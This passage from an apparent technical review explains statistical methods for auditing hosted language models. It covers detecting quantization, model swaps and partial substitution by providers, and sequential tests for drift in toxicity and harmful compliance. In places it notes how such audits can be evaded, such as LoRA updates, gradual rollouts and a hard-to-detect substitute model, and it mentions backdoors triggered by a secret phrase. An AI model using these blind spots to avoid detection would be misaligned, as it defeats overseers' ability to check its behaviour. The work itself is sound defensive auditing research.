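| 0.01 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 1 | 76% |

The best significance level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false alarm wastes a day of an engineer's time and a missed change does as much damage as 30 wasted days, the total loss is about 110 days at the 0.05 level, 133 at 0.01, 136 at 0.10 and 207 at 0.001. Of these four levels, 0.05 gives the smallest loss when a miss is between about 19 and 65 times as harmful as a false alarm. The best level is 0.01 when a miss is between 3 and 19 times as harmful, and 0.001 when it is less than 3 times as harmful.

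On the ROC curve, the cheapest threshold is the point where the slope equals

((1 − π) × cost of a false alarm) / (π × cost of a miss)

In the example, this is 99/30, or 3.3. The auditor should keep raising α while each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 3.3 points of true positives. The auditor can't use the AUC to find where to stop, because it averages over the whole curve, including thresholds at which the auditor would investigate half of all unchanged updates.

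Some auditors can't quantify the harm of a miss and instead set limits on both kinds of error. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can recognise in advance that an AI system is about to do something unethical. It assumes that 8% of cases are unethical and calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of them and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that misses exactly 25% can then have a false positive rate of at most 2.8%. If only 1% of cases were unethical, the same limits would require a false positive rate of at most about 0.3%.

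Collecting more outputs is often the solution that takes the least time and money. With twice as many outputs per version, the test in the table would find 7.5 of the 10 real changes at the 0.001 level and still raise only about one false alarm. The total would fall from 110 days to about 76, not counting the price of the extra outputs.

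## How well do published audits detect changes in hosted models?

An auditor needs to know a test's real error rates to choose a threshold. Researchers have measured these rates for several tests of hosted models. In controlled experiments, they alter a model themselves and count how often the test detects the change. They also apply the tests to commercial *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider), where outsiders rarely know what has changed.

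### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers who want to know whether a provider of a Llama model, for example, is serving the weights that Meta released. The provider may have quantized the model, or it may watermark the text by slightly biasing the choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference weights have the same output distribution for the test prompts.

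The main experiment used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. The researchers drew 250 replies from each version, an average of ten per prompt, and cut them off at 50 tokens. They compared the two sets by squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the Hamming kernel, applied only to replies to the same prompt. Because they had the reference weights, they could find the null distribution by drawing fresh pairs of samples from the unchanged model instead of shuffling.

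They planted four changes in five Llama and Mistral models: a watermark, and quantization from 32 bits per weight to 16, 8 or 4. At the 0.05 level, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker against the 16-bit versions, and larger samples helped only slowly. An appendix breaks down the other results by model and adds three more models:

| Model | Watermark | 8-bit | 4-bit | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
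| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 79% | 93% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 8% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30% | 89% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 36% | 99% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 75% | 24% | 63% | 6% |

The false alarm rates in the last column are close to the intended 5%, but the power depends heavily on the model. The test nearly always detects 8-bit quantization in the 70B models and almost never in Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2. Some of the high figures may also come from models that were easy to detect because quantization had broken them. On coding problems, the 4-bit versions of both 8B Llama models had zero accuracy, and Llama 3.1's replies included nonsense such as "simulation" followed by a row of exclamation marks. Detecting these versions is weak evidence that the test would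 detect a 4-bit version with milder damage.

Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. The test detected every swap between model families, even when it compared characters instead of tokens, which lowers its power. For swaps between two Llama models, its power ranged from 53% to 100%. When Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on code, the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code.

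### Eleven flagged endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four Llama models. Providers commonly run models at either 32 or 16 bits, so the researchers accepted both. A test rejected an endpoint only if its replies differed significantly, at the 0.01 level, from those of both versions. The researchers repeated each test on different samples and flagged the endpoint if at least half the repetitions rejected it. Each audit cost less than a dollar in API fees.

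The audit flagged 11 endpoints: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. At least one of these verdicts was close. In the combined results, the test rejected Amazon's Llama 3 70B in 58% of repetitions, but a separate table for the same Wikipedia task gives 32%, and at that rate the endpoint would have passed.

The 20 passes are weaker evidence than the 11 failures, because requiring a difference from both references reduces power. With these stricter rules, the test still detected planted 8-bit quantization in at least 92% of runs for the two 70B models, but in at most 12% for the two 8B models. It detected watermarks in at most half the runs for any model. Together AI said at the time that it used quantization, and all its endpoints passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper says that he did not share the results with the company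 before publication.)

### Distance and quality

A flagged endpoint may be better than the reference model, worse or equally good. Gao and colleagues estimated how far each endpoint's text was from text generated with the reference weights. On the Wikipedia task, the squared MMD was 0.03 for Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, the same as for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

For coding problems, the researchers could also check whether the replies were correct. Across pairs of versions, the distance explained 39% of the variance in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how loose the connection can be:

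| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on coding problems | Share of coding tests that rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 72% | 29% |
| Fireworks | 68% | 100% |
| Reference, 32-bit | 67% | 10% |
| Together | 66% | 27% |
| Deepinfra | 64% | 19% |
| Amazon | 52% | 100% |
| Reference, 16-bit | 39% | 2% |
| Groq | 26% | 98% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 100% |

The test rejected Fireworks every time, although Fireworks solved the problems as often as the 32-bit reference. It rejected Groq almost as consistently, where a customer would have lost more than half the accuracy. The two accepted references differ in accuracy by 28 points, a surprisingly large gap for a change of precision, so an endpoint could pass the audit at either level. On this task, the test also raised false alarms in 10% of runs of the 32-bit reference against itself, although the significance level was 1%.

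Gao and colleagues suggest examining the replies by hand when the distance is large, which is most useful for tasks that have no automatic check.

### One token instead of fifty

A test that compares text has to estimate probabilities by counting replies. Suppose a model's probability of starting its reply with "Yes" rises from 50% to 51%. To detect this with 80% power, an auditor would need about 39,000 replies from each version. If the API also reports the probability, a few replies may be enough. The logarithm of the probability rises by 0.02, and if server noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.01, an auditor with ten replies per version would detect the change about 99% of the time.

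Chauvin and colleagues' method, log probability tracking, compares two versions of a model using the log probabilities of the first token after the prompt "x". APIs list only the most likely tokens, so if a token is missing from one reply's list, the researchers assign it the lowest value on that list. They then use a permutation test to calculate a p-value for the null hypothesis that the log probabilities have the same distribution in both versions. The method works only where the provider reports log probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers.

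To compare tests, they built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model. Some variants are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others have random noise added to their weights or a share of their weights set to zero (pruning). They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They compared each variant with its original 1,000 times and each original with itself 1,000 times. The AUC here is the probability that a comparison with a variant gives a larger test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself.

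| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The accuracy test compares the two versions question by question, so gains and losses do not cancel out. Its interval overlaps with log probability tracking's, so the benchmark as a whole gives only weak evidence that either method detects more. The difference in cost is clear, as is log probability tracking's advantage on very small changes. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning removed only 0.1% of the weights. The accuracy test reached it only when pruning removed about 6% of the weights, and Model Equality Testing only when it removed half of them.

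All three tests performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. This is a practical weakness because many developers use LoRA, though real fine-tuning usually takes far more than a few steps.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

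Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. Each hour, they compared an endpoint's latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They declared a change if the test statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They didn't use the benchmarked test's p-values to raise alarms. Monitoring time totalled 42.8 years across the endpoints, so hourly tests at the 0.05 level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed.

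This rule produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with open weights, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid counterparts changed too, so the number of separate events may be smaller.

The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate in the field. The AUC of 0.915 is not a substitute, because it describes a different alarm rule on different models. The number of missed changes is also unknown. A provider that moved traffic to a new version gradually over several weeks might never produce a large enough day-to-day jump to trigger the alarm.

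### Prompts on a knife edge

*Border inputs* make it possible to detect small changes without log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, defines them as prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the likeliest first token. Suppose two tokens have exactly equal scores, and an update raises one score by 0.01. If d is the gap between the scores and T is the temperature, the probability of the favoured token is

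1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/T</sup>)

If a model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, an update that slightly favours one can be much easier to detect at a low temperature. At temperature 1, the update raises that token's probability from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to detect. At temperature 0.001, it raises the probability to 99.995%, and a handful of replies is enough to detect the change. If one token had already been well ahead, the model would have given the same answer at this low temperature before and after the update.

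B3IT sends many short random prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer, which are called border inputs. Exact ties between the most likely tokens should be extremely rare, but the researchers found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They attribute this to rounding and to random variation between requests caused by server load. A provider that eliminated this variation would probably make the method harder to use. Merely moving the model to different hardware might also set off an alarm.

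In its simplest form, the test rejects the null hypothesis of unchanged weights whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples. The experiments collected just three new replies to each of five prompts, which is too few for this rule. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies all contain the same token 25% of the time, so with five prompts an unchanged model would trigger a false alarm in about 76% of tests. The experiments therefore used a graded measure, the average *total variation distance* between the old and new answers. For each prompt, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two samples.

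On TinyChange variants of nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly testing. When also run at temperature zero, Model Equality Testing had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67. Log probability tracking was slightly better than B3IT where the API supports it. After a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest such change in the benchmark, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87.

The researchers also used B3IT to monitor 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition, which would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. However, the two studies used different endpoints and rules, and eight is a small number. The rule may also have missed some slight updates, because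 an update that makes the model always return the same one of its two usual tokens for each prompt gives a distance of about 0.5, the threshold.

One of the eight alarms has independent confirmation. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters on January 29. Two other alarms, on DeepSeek endpoints at other providers, may reflect a similar swap.

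### When honest providers differ from each other

All these tests can flag an honest provider, because two companies may serve the same weights with different default temperatures, penalties for repeating words, or system prompts. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies treat such settings as legitimate and look only for *partial substitution*, in which a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model.

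This requires a *composite* null hypothesis, which covers a set of distributions. Here, the hypothesis is that the advertised model generated all the replies under at least one legitimate configuration. The auditor may reject it only if the replies are implausible under every legitimate configuration. Gao and colleagues accept two configurations, 32-bit and 16-bit weights, while Mei and colleagues use 16 to 19.

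Each extra configuration protects honest providers and makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 4% to 6%, but legitimate settings alone can raise it to 5%. The auditor must then distinguish 6% from 5%, which takes about 8,150 requests per version instead of 1,860.

API-TAIL reduces this loss by using the fact that a setting affects all replies, while partial substitution affects only some. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how surprising each reply is. The surprise s<sub>t</sub> of the token at position t is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. H<sub>t</sub> is the average surprise that the model's own choices would have at that position, and σ<sub>t</sub> is their standard deviation. The score of a whole reply is

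z = Σ (s<sub>t</sub> − H<sub>t</sub>) / √(Σ σ<sub>t</sub>²)

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at each of 30 positions. An ordinary reply contains about three of the unlikely tokens and has a z of about zero. z exceeds 3 only when a reply contains at least eight of them, which happens in about 0.8% of the model's own replies.

The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. The test then counts the replies with a z above 3. The researchers set the threshold by simulating honest audits under every legitimate configuration and taking the highest 95th percentile of this count. With 200 replies, the threshold allowed between 5 and 8 such replies, depending on the model and the type of request.

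The team tested this on two open models from 2026, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The highest false alarm rate on 26 endpoints they classed as honest was 6.9%. They relied on the providers' own descriptions and a short technical check to class them, so some of those providers could have been cheating undetected.

To measure power, the researchers mixed replies from a substitute model into replies they had generated with the real one. The table shows how often the audit detected the mixture when 10% of 200 replies came from a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B. Short replies had up to 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

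| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

For Gemma, the power was between 89% and 100%. The median over all 16 combinations was 99%, but a dishonest provider could choose the substitute that is hardest to detect. On long replies, the audit almost never detected the previous Qwen release when it came from the developer's own platform, with power of at most 7% even when that model wrote a quarter of the replies. The platform's default settings may keep the older model's text close to what the newer model would write.

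The results also depend on which configurations are treated as legitimate. When the researchers removed the five configurations with penalties for repetition and similar settings, the false alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. They had included penalties partly because they had found one on that endpoint in an earlier study. An auditor who knows less about the providers might leave out a setting that matters and accuse an honest provider.

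### Comparing the four methods

| | Model Equality Testing | Log probability tracking | B3IT | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Same output distribution as the reference | Same distribution of log probabilities | Same weights | Advertised model wrote every reply, under some legitimate configuration |
| What the auditor needs | Replies from both versions | Log probabilities | Replies at very low temperature | Replies and the model's weights |
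| Planted changes | Quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning, swaps | Fine-tuning, pruning, noise | Fine-tuning, pruning, noise | 5% to 25% of replies from another model |
| New replies per test | 250 of up to 50 tokens | 10 of one token | 15 of one token | 200 of up to 30 or 400 tokens |
| Main result | Median power of 77.4% | AUC of 0.915 | AUC of 0.90 | Median power of 99% for 10% substitution |
| False alarms | 4% to 7% on unchanged models | No rate at a fixed threshold | No rate at a fixed threshold | At most 6.9% on 26 endpoints |
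| Field results | 11 of 31 endpoints flagged (2024) | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints (2025) | 8 of 53 endpoints changed (2026) | Used only to measure false alarms |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because results for the same method vary widely between studies. Model Equality Testing, which appears in all four, has a median power of 77.4% in its own paper, an AUC of 0.67 in the log probability paper, and an AUC of up to 0.88 in the B3IT paper. In the experiments by Mei and colleagues, its power against 10% substitution is zero. The order of the tests can also change. The algebra test beat Model Equality Testing on TinyChange as a whole in the first comparison but did worse on fine-tuned models in the second.

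Differences between the planted changes explain much of this variation. If a share ρ of the replies comes from another model, the squared MMD is ρ² times what it would be if all of them did, so 10% substitution would reduce it from, for example, 0.03 to 0.0003. In its own paper, Model Equality Testing also detected a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 in at least 97% of tests. An auditor who accepts a range of temperatures as legitimate therefore has to set the threshold too high for a small share of substituted replies to reach. The comparison used adapted versions of the test, mostly with two replies per prompt instead of ten, but a separate check with ten also gave zero.

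The summary measures also differ, because power depends on one significance level, whereas AUC covers all of them. If a test statistic followed a normal distribution with the same spread for changed and unchanged models, a power of 77.4% at the 0.05 level would correspond to an AUC of about 0.955. Tests with the same average AUC can also perform very differently on individual variants. The average of 0.915 could come from a test that detected 83% of the variants perfectly and was no better than chance on the rest, or from one that did moderately well on all of them.

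The best test therefore depends on the auditor's question and access. Log probability tracking is the cheapest way to detect a change, where the API allows it, and B3IT is the next cheapest. API-TAIL suits a customer who suspects occasional substitution and has the weights of the advertised model. All the controlled experiments started with open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, so the power of these tests on the largest commercial models is unknown.

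### Do tiny changes to the weights matter?

TinyChange counts a variant as changed if its weights differ, even if its answers don't. A single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation counts as a change, and a test that doesn't flag it loses points, although a user would probably never notice the difference. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues traced one of the 37 alarms to an endpoint where the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed. They think the provider made a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text.

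Such a sensitive test is still useful. An attacker could train a model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. An audit that scores replies to harmful requests would miss this unless it happened to include the phrase, but the training would alter the weights and might shift the probabilities after "x". Scientists trying to reproduce an experiment also want to know about any change, however small.

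However, a test that is extremely sensitive to changes in the weights can still miss important changes in behaviour. If a provider removed a separate filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, more of those requests would succeed, but the reply to the test prompt "x" would stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with settings that shorten long replies without affecting the first token.

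They recommend log probability tracking as a cheap first step that triggers a more thorough investigation. For the change from 4% to 6%, the alarm would not show the direction or size of the change, so the auditor would still have to send about 1,860 harmful requests to the new version. At the rate of suspected changes in their study, the auditor would have to do this less than once a year per endpoint. The auditor would also need as many replies from the old version, collected before the alarm.

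## How can an audit allow small changes and keep running?

An auditor who watches a hosted model for months has two problems. With enough requests, a test of exact equality flags harmless differences, such as those between two servers. Every new test also adds another chance of a false alarm. The auditor can solve the first problem by setting a *tolerance*, written ε (epsilon), and testing whether the change is larger than ε. A *sequential test* solves the second by keeping the overall risk of a false alarm below alpha, even if the auditor checks the result after every batch of replies.

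### Two opposite tests

Suppose a developer tolerates a change of up to 1 percentage point in harmful compliance. To justify an alarm, an auditor tests the null hypothesis that the change is at most 1 point, and rejecting it shows that the change is too large. A non-significant result doesn't show that the model stayed within the tolerance.

To show that the model stayed within the tolerance, the auditor needs the opposite null hypothesis, that the rate has risen or fallen by at least 1 point. This is called *equivalence testing*. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes it as shifting the burden of proof, since the researcher has to demonstrate equivalence. Singh (2026) makes the same point with the phrase "detection is not certification" in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*.

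The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One test checks whether the data rule out a rise of ε or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a fall of ε or more. The auditor concludes that the change is within the tolerance only if both are ruled out. If each test uses a significance level of 0.05, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −ε and +ε. If the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, the auditor can raise an alarm. If it lies only partly within the tolerance, the audit is undecided. The table applies this to an observed rise from 4% to 6%.

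| Requests per version | 90% interval for the change | Tolerance of 1 point | Tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.6 to +5.6 points | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1,000 | +0.4 to +3.6 points | Undecided | Undecided |
| 10,000 | +1.5 to +2.5 points | Exceeded | Not exceeded |

Certifying that a change is small takes a lot of data. If both versions comply with exactly 4% of requests, an auditor needs about 6,600 requests per version for an 80% chance of certifying that the change is less than 1 point. If the true rate has risen by half a point, which is within the tolerance, the auditor needs about 20,000 per version.

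Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, such as a quantized one, performs as well as the original. None of them stated a tolerance in advance. For test questions that both models answer, Singh calculates the number required as

n = c × ((1.645 + 0.842) / ε)²

where c is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, c is typically 14% for a compressed model. The formula gives 962 questions for a tolerance of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point.

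These numbers are too low to give the 80% power that Singh claims when the two models are equally accurate. They give each one-sided test an 80% chance of success, but certification requires both tests to succeed. Since the two never fail together, their 20% failure rates add up, and certification fails 40% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the power to 80% and increases the requirement for a 2-point tolerance from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

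### How repeated looks create false alarms

Repeated testing is also a problem in clinical trials, where researchers often check the results every few months and stop early if one treatment seems better. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this leads to a false conclusion when the two treatments are equally good. The table also gives the stricter significance level needed at each check to keep the overall rate of false conclusions at 5%.

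| Number of looks | False alarm rate with 0.05 at each look | Level per look for an overall rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

With unlimited looks, the false positive rate reaches 100%. These figures are for data that accumulate, so each look reuses everything collected earlier. If an auditor draws new samples for every test, the p-values are independent and the rate rises faster, to 23% after 5 tests and 40% after 10.

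Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, 53% of patients had responded to one treatment and 34% to the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. This would be significant if the data had been tested only once, but five looks require a p-value below 0.0158, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

The correction works only if the researcher decides in advance how many times to test, which someone who monitors a model indefinitely can't do. At the 0.05 level, hourly tests of the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored would raise about 227 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one a year would require a significance level of about 0.0000006.

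Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran an ordinary test on a rolling window of recent scores from a judge model, repeating it each time a new score arrived. The paper describes this as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

### Betting that the model has changed

The test by Richter and colleagues, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, doesn't require a fixed number of looks. It extends an earlier test by Pandeva and colleagues that had no tolerance. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the model has changed by more than ε. If it has not, the bets do not make money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. The auditor repeats these steps:

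1. Send a new batch of prompts to both the baseline model and the current one.
2. Give each reply a behaviour score between 0 and 1.
3. Feed the scores into a small neural network, φ, trained on all earlier batches to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline and lower values to scores typical of the current model.
4. Calculate a *betting score* for each prompt and multiply the wealth by it.
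5. Declare a change and stop if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for an alpha of 0.05. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new batch and continue.

If b is the baseline's behaviour score on a prompt and b′ is the current model's, the betting score is

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e<sup>ε</sup>

Suppose the tolerance is zero and the network gives 0.2 to harmless replies and −0.2 to toxic ones. If the baseline's reply is harmless and the current model's is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.6, and if both replies are of the same kind, it doesn't change. The network's output must be between −½ and ½, so the wealth can never become negative.

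If the wealth grows 1.5-fold with each batch, it is 17.1 after seven batches and 25.6 after eight, so the auditor declares a change at the eighth batch, or after 800 prompts if each batch has 100. In a real audit the wealth goes up and down, and it usually grows little in the first few batches because the network has not yet learned to detect the change.

The tolerance applies to the *neural-network distance*, which is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network φ can achieve. The Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy have the same form but use other families of functions. For a behaviour score of 0 or 1, the best network outputs almost ½ for one value and almost −½ for the other, so the distance nearly equals the difference in rates. For the change from 4% to 6%, the distance is just under 0.02.

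### Why false alarms stay below alpha

Suppose the true distance is at most ε. The auditor fixes the network before the new replies arrive, so the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) on those replies is at most ε, whatever happened in earlier batches. The average betting score is then at most

(1 + ε) / e<sup>ε</sup> ≤ 1

because e<sup>ε</sup> is never smaller than 1 + ε. Whatever the gambler's wealth is now, its expected value after the next prompt is no higher. The gambler therefore can't raise the average final wealth above the starting value of 1 by choosing when to stop.

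Suppose the auditor stops when the wealth reaches 20 or after n batches, whichever comes first. Let r be the share of such audits that reach 20. Those audits contribute at least 20r to the average final wealth, and the others contribute at least zero. Since the average is at most 1, r is at most 1/20, or 5%. This is true for every n, so it is also true for an audit that never ends. This result is called Ville's inequality, after a 1939 book by Jean Ville, and a wealth process with this property is called an *e-process*.

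Richter and colleagues' version of the proof relies on the claim that the current wealth and the next betting score are independent. That isn't strictly true, because the same earlier replies determine the wealth and train the network. The proof needs only the average betting score given the past, which is how Li proves the guarantee for a related test.

With one such test per endpoint, an auditor could monitor 189 unchanged endpoints forever and expect fewer than ten of them ever to raise a false alarm, instead of getting 227 false alarms a day. The prompts in each batch have to be new random draws from the same source, and the auditor needs real replies from the baseline model, either new or stored. Some monitors instead use an advance estimate of what normal scores look like, which weakens the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses a monitor that follows a single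 run of a model and bets on whether its final output will be wrong. Because the monitor estimates the odds from a calibration sample, its limit on false alarms holds only with high probability.

### What the tolerance costs in power

With a tolerance of zero, the gambler does best against the change from 4% to 6% by staking about a fifth of the wealth on each prompt. If the two models' replies are independent, the wealth then grows by about 0.21% per prompt and takes about 1,400 prompts on average to reach 20. This assumes that the network's bets are optimal from the first prompt. A fixed-size test needs 1,860 requests per version for 80% power, so being able to check the results at any time requires little extra data here.

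A tolerance makes detection much harder. With ε at 0.01, or about 1 percentage point, the gambler loses 1% of the wealth on every prompt, nearly five times what the bets earn. The wealth shrinks towards zero. With this bet, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever detecting the change, even though the change is twice the tolerance. Compliance would have to rise from 4% to about 9% for the wealth to tend to grow.

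Richter and colleagues state that a suitable network can make the wealth grow whenever the true distance exceeds ε. This is correct when ε is zero, but the example shows that it can be wrong otherwise. They guarantee that the test eventually detects any change above the tolerance only if the network's bets keep making money, which no network can achieve in the example. The limit on false alarms still holds. But for rare behaviours, an auditor who sets ε to the largest acceptable change may miss changes several times as large.

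### Toxicity experiments

The first experiments tested for any change at all, with ε at zero. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten checkpoints of each. The models then continued prompts from a public collection designed to provoke toxic text, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity. The researchers ran the test 48 times per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts each time.

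For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of cases even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones. The figure in the conference version by Richter and colleagues shows one Wasserstein distance of 0.001 and seven between 0.031 and 0.045. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about changes between 0.001 and 0.031, where many ordinary updates might fall.

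To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. They ran 24 tests per model, with up to 4,000 prompts in each test. No model had more than one false alarm, so the rate stayed below 5%, but with so few tests this is weak evidence on its own. They also compared each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints with itself. Nine had no false alarms and one had two (8%), for a total of 2 in 240 tests.

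A further experiment compared the method with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two sets of scores have the same distribution. The researchers applied both after every 25 prompts, up to 160 times per run. The repeated standard test raised false alarms in 8.3%, 0% and 8.3% of runs for the three models, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for the betting test. Over 72 runs per test, the standard test raised 4 false alarms and the betting test raised 1, too few to show a clear difference. Pocock's figures would suggest a false alarm rate of around 40% for a standard test repeated this many times. The observed rate was probably lower because both samples were responses to the same prompts, which makes a test that assumes independent samples too cautious.

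The experiments with a tolerance used five versions of Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation or writing code. This training raised the average toxicity of the replies. The most toxic of the five, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was even more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

Richter and colleagues tested each version at tolerances from 0.0038 to 0.076, running each test 24 times with 4,000 prompts. At the low end, the test flagged all five versions every time. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached a version's estimated distance from the original, and at high tolerances the test never flagged any.

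For one version, the audit raised 3 alarms in 24 runs (12.5%) at each of two tolerances above the version's estimated distance. Richter and colleagues count these as false alarms and put the probability of such a result at 8.6% or less. If the true rate is 5%, 8.6% is the probability of exactly three false alarms, and the probability of three or more is 11.6%. A few results like this are unsurprising with so many combinations of versions and tolerances.

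The alarms may have been correct, because the true distance may have been above the tolerance. The researchers estimated the distance from the betting scores that their trained networks achieved. This measures roughly how fast the wealth grew, which is less than the distance as they defined it. The estimates also kept rising as the networks got more training data, and for the two more heavily altered checkpoints they examined, the estimates had not settled even after the whole collection of prompts. An auditor should estimate ε with the same batch size and maximum number of prompts as the audit itself.

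### How large should the tolerance be?

Richter and colleagues set their tolerances by measuring how far a familiar change moves the scores. The tolerance of 0.0038 is the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, including a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7 and a limit of 250 tokens instead of 100. An update passes if it changes toxicity no more than those settings do. Such a tolerance is easy to measure for any behaviour, but it doesn't show that an update that passes is harmless, because a higher temperature might itself make a model unacceptably toxic.

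Their translation audits show how much an audit's result depends on the familiar change used for comparison. The researchers asked whether replacing Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model, would change translation quality more than adding worked examples to Llama's prompt. They scored each translation with BLEU, which compares it with a reference translation.

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
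|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, simple prompt | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3, prompt with examples | 0.177 | 0.121 |
| Aya, simple prompt | 0.297 | 0.123 |
| Tolerance | 0.0072 | 0.0604 |
| Result | Change detected in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts | No change detected in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

For the larger models, the examples happened to help Llama a lot, which made the tolerance more than eight times as large. Aya's average score was 55% higher than Llama's with the simple prompt, yet this counted as an acceptable change. A company checking whether its translations had changed would probably consider that difference too large to accept.

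Other researchers have chosen tolerances by comparing them with differences they already knew. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tests whether eight models are equivalent to within 5 percentage points, a tolerance chosen because two groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* allows 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. Neither rule suits a rare and serious behaviour, since a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations would let the rate of harmful compliance nearly double from 4%.

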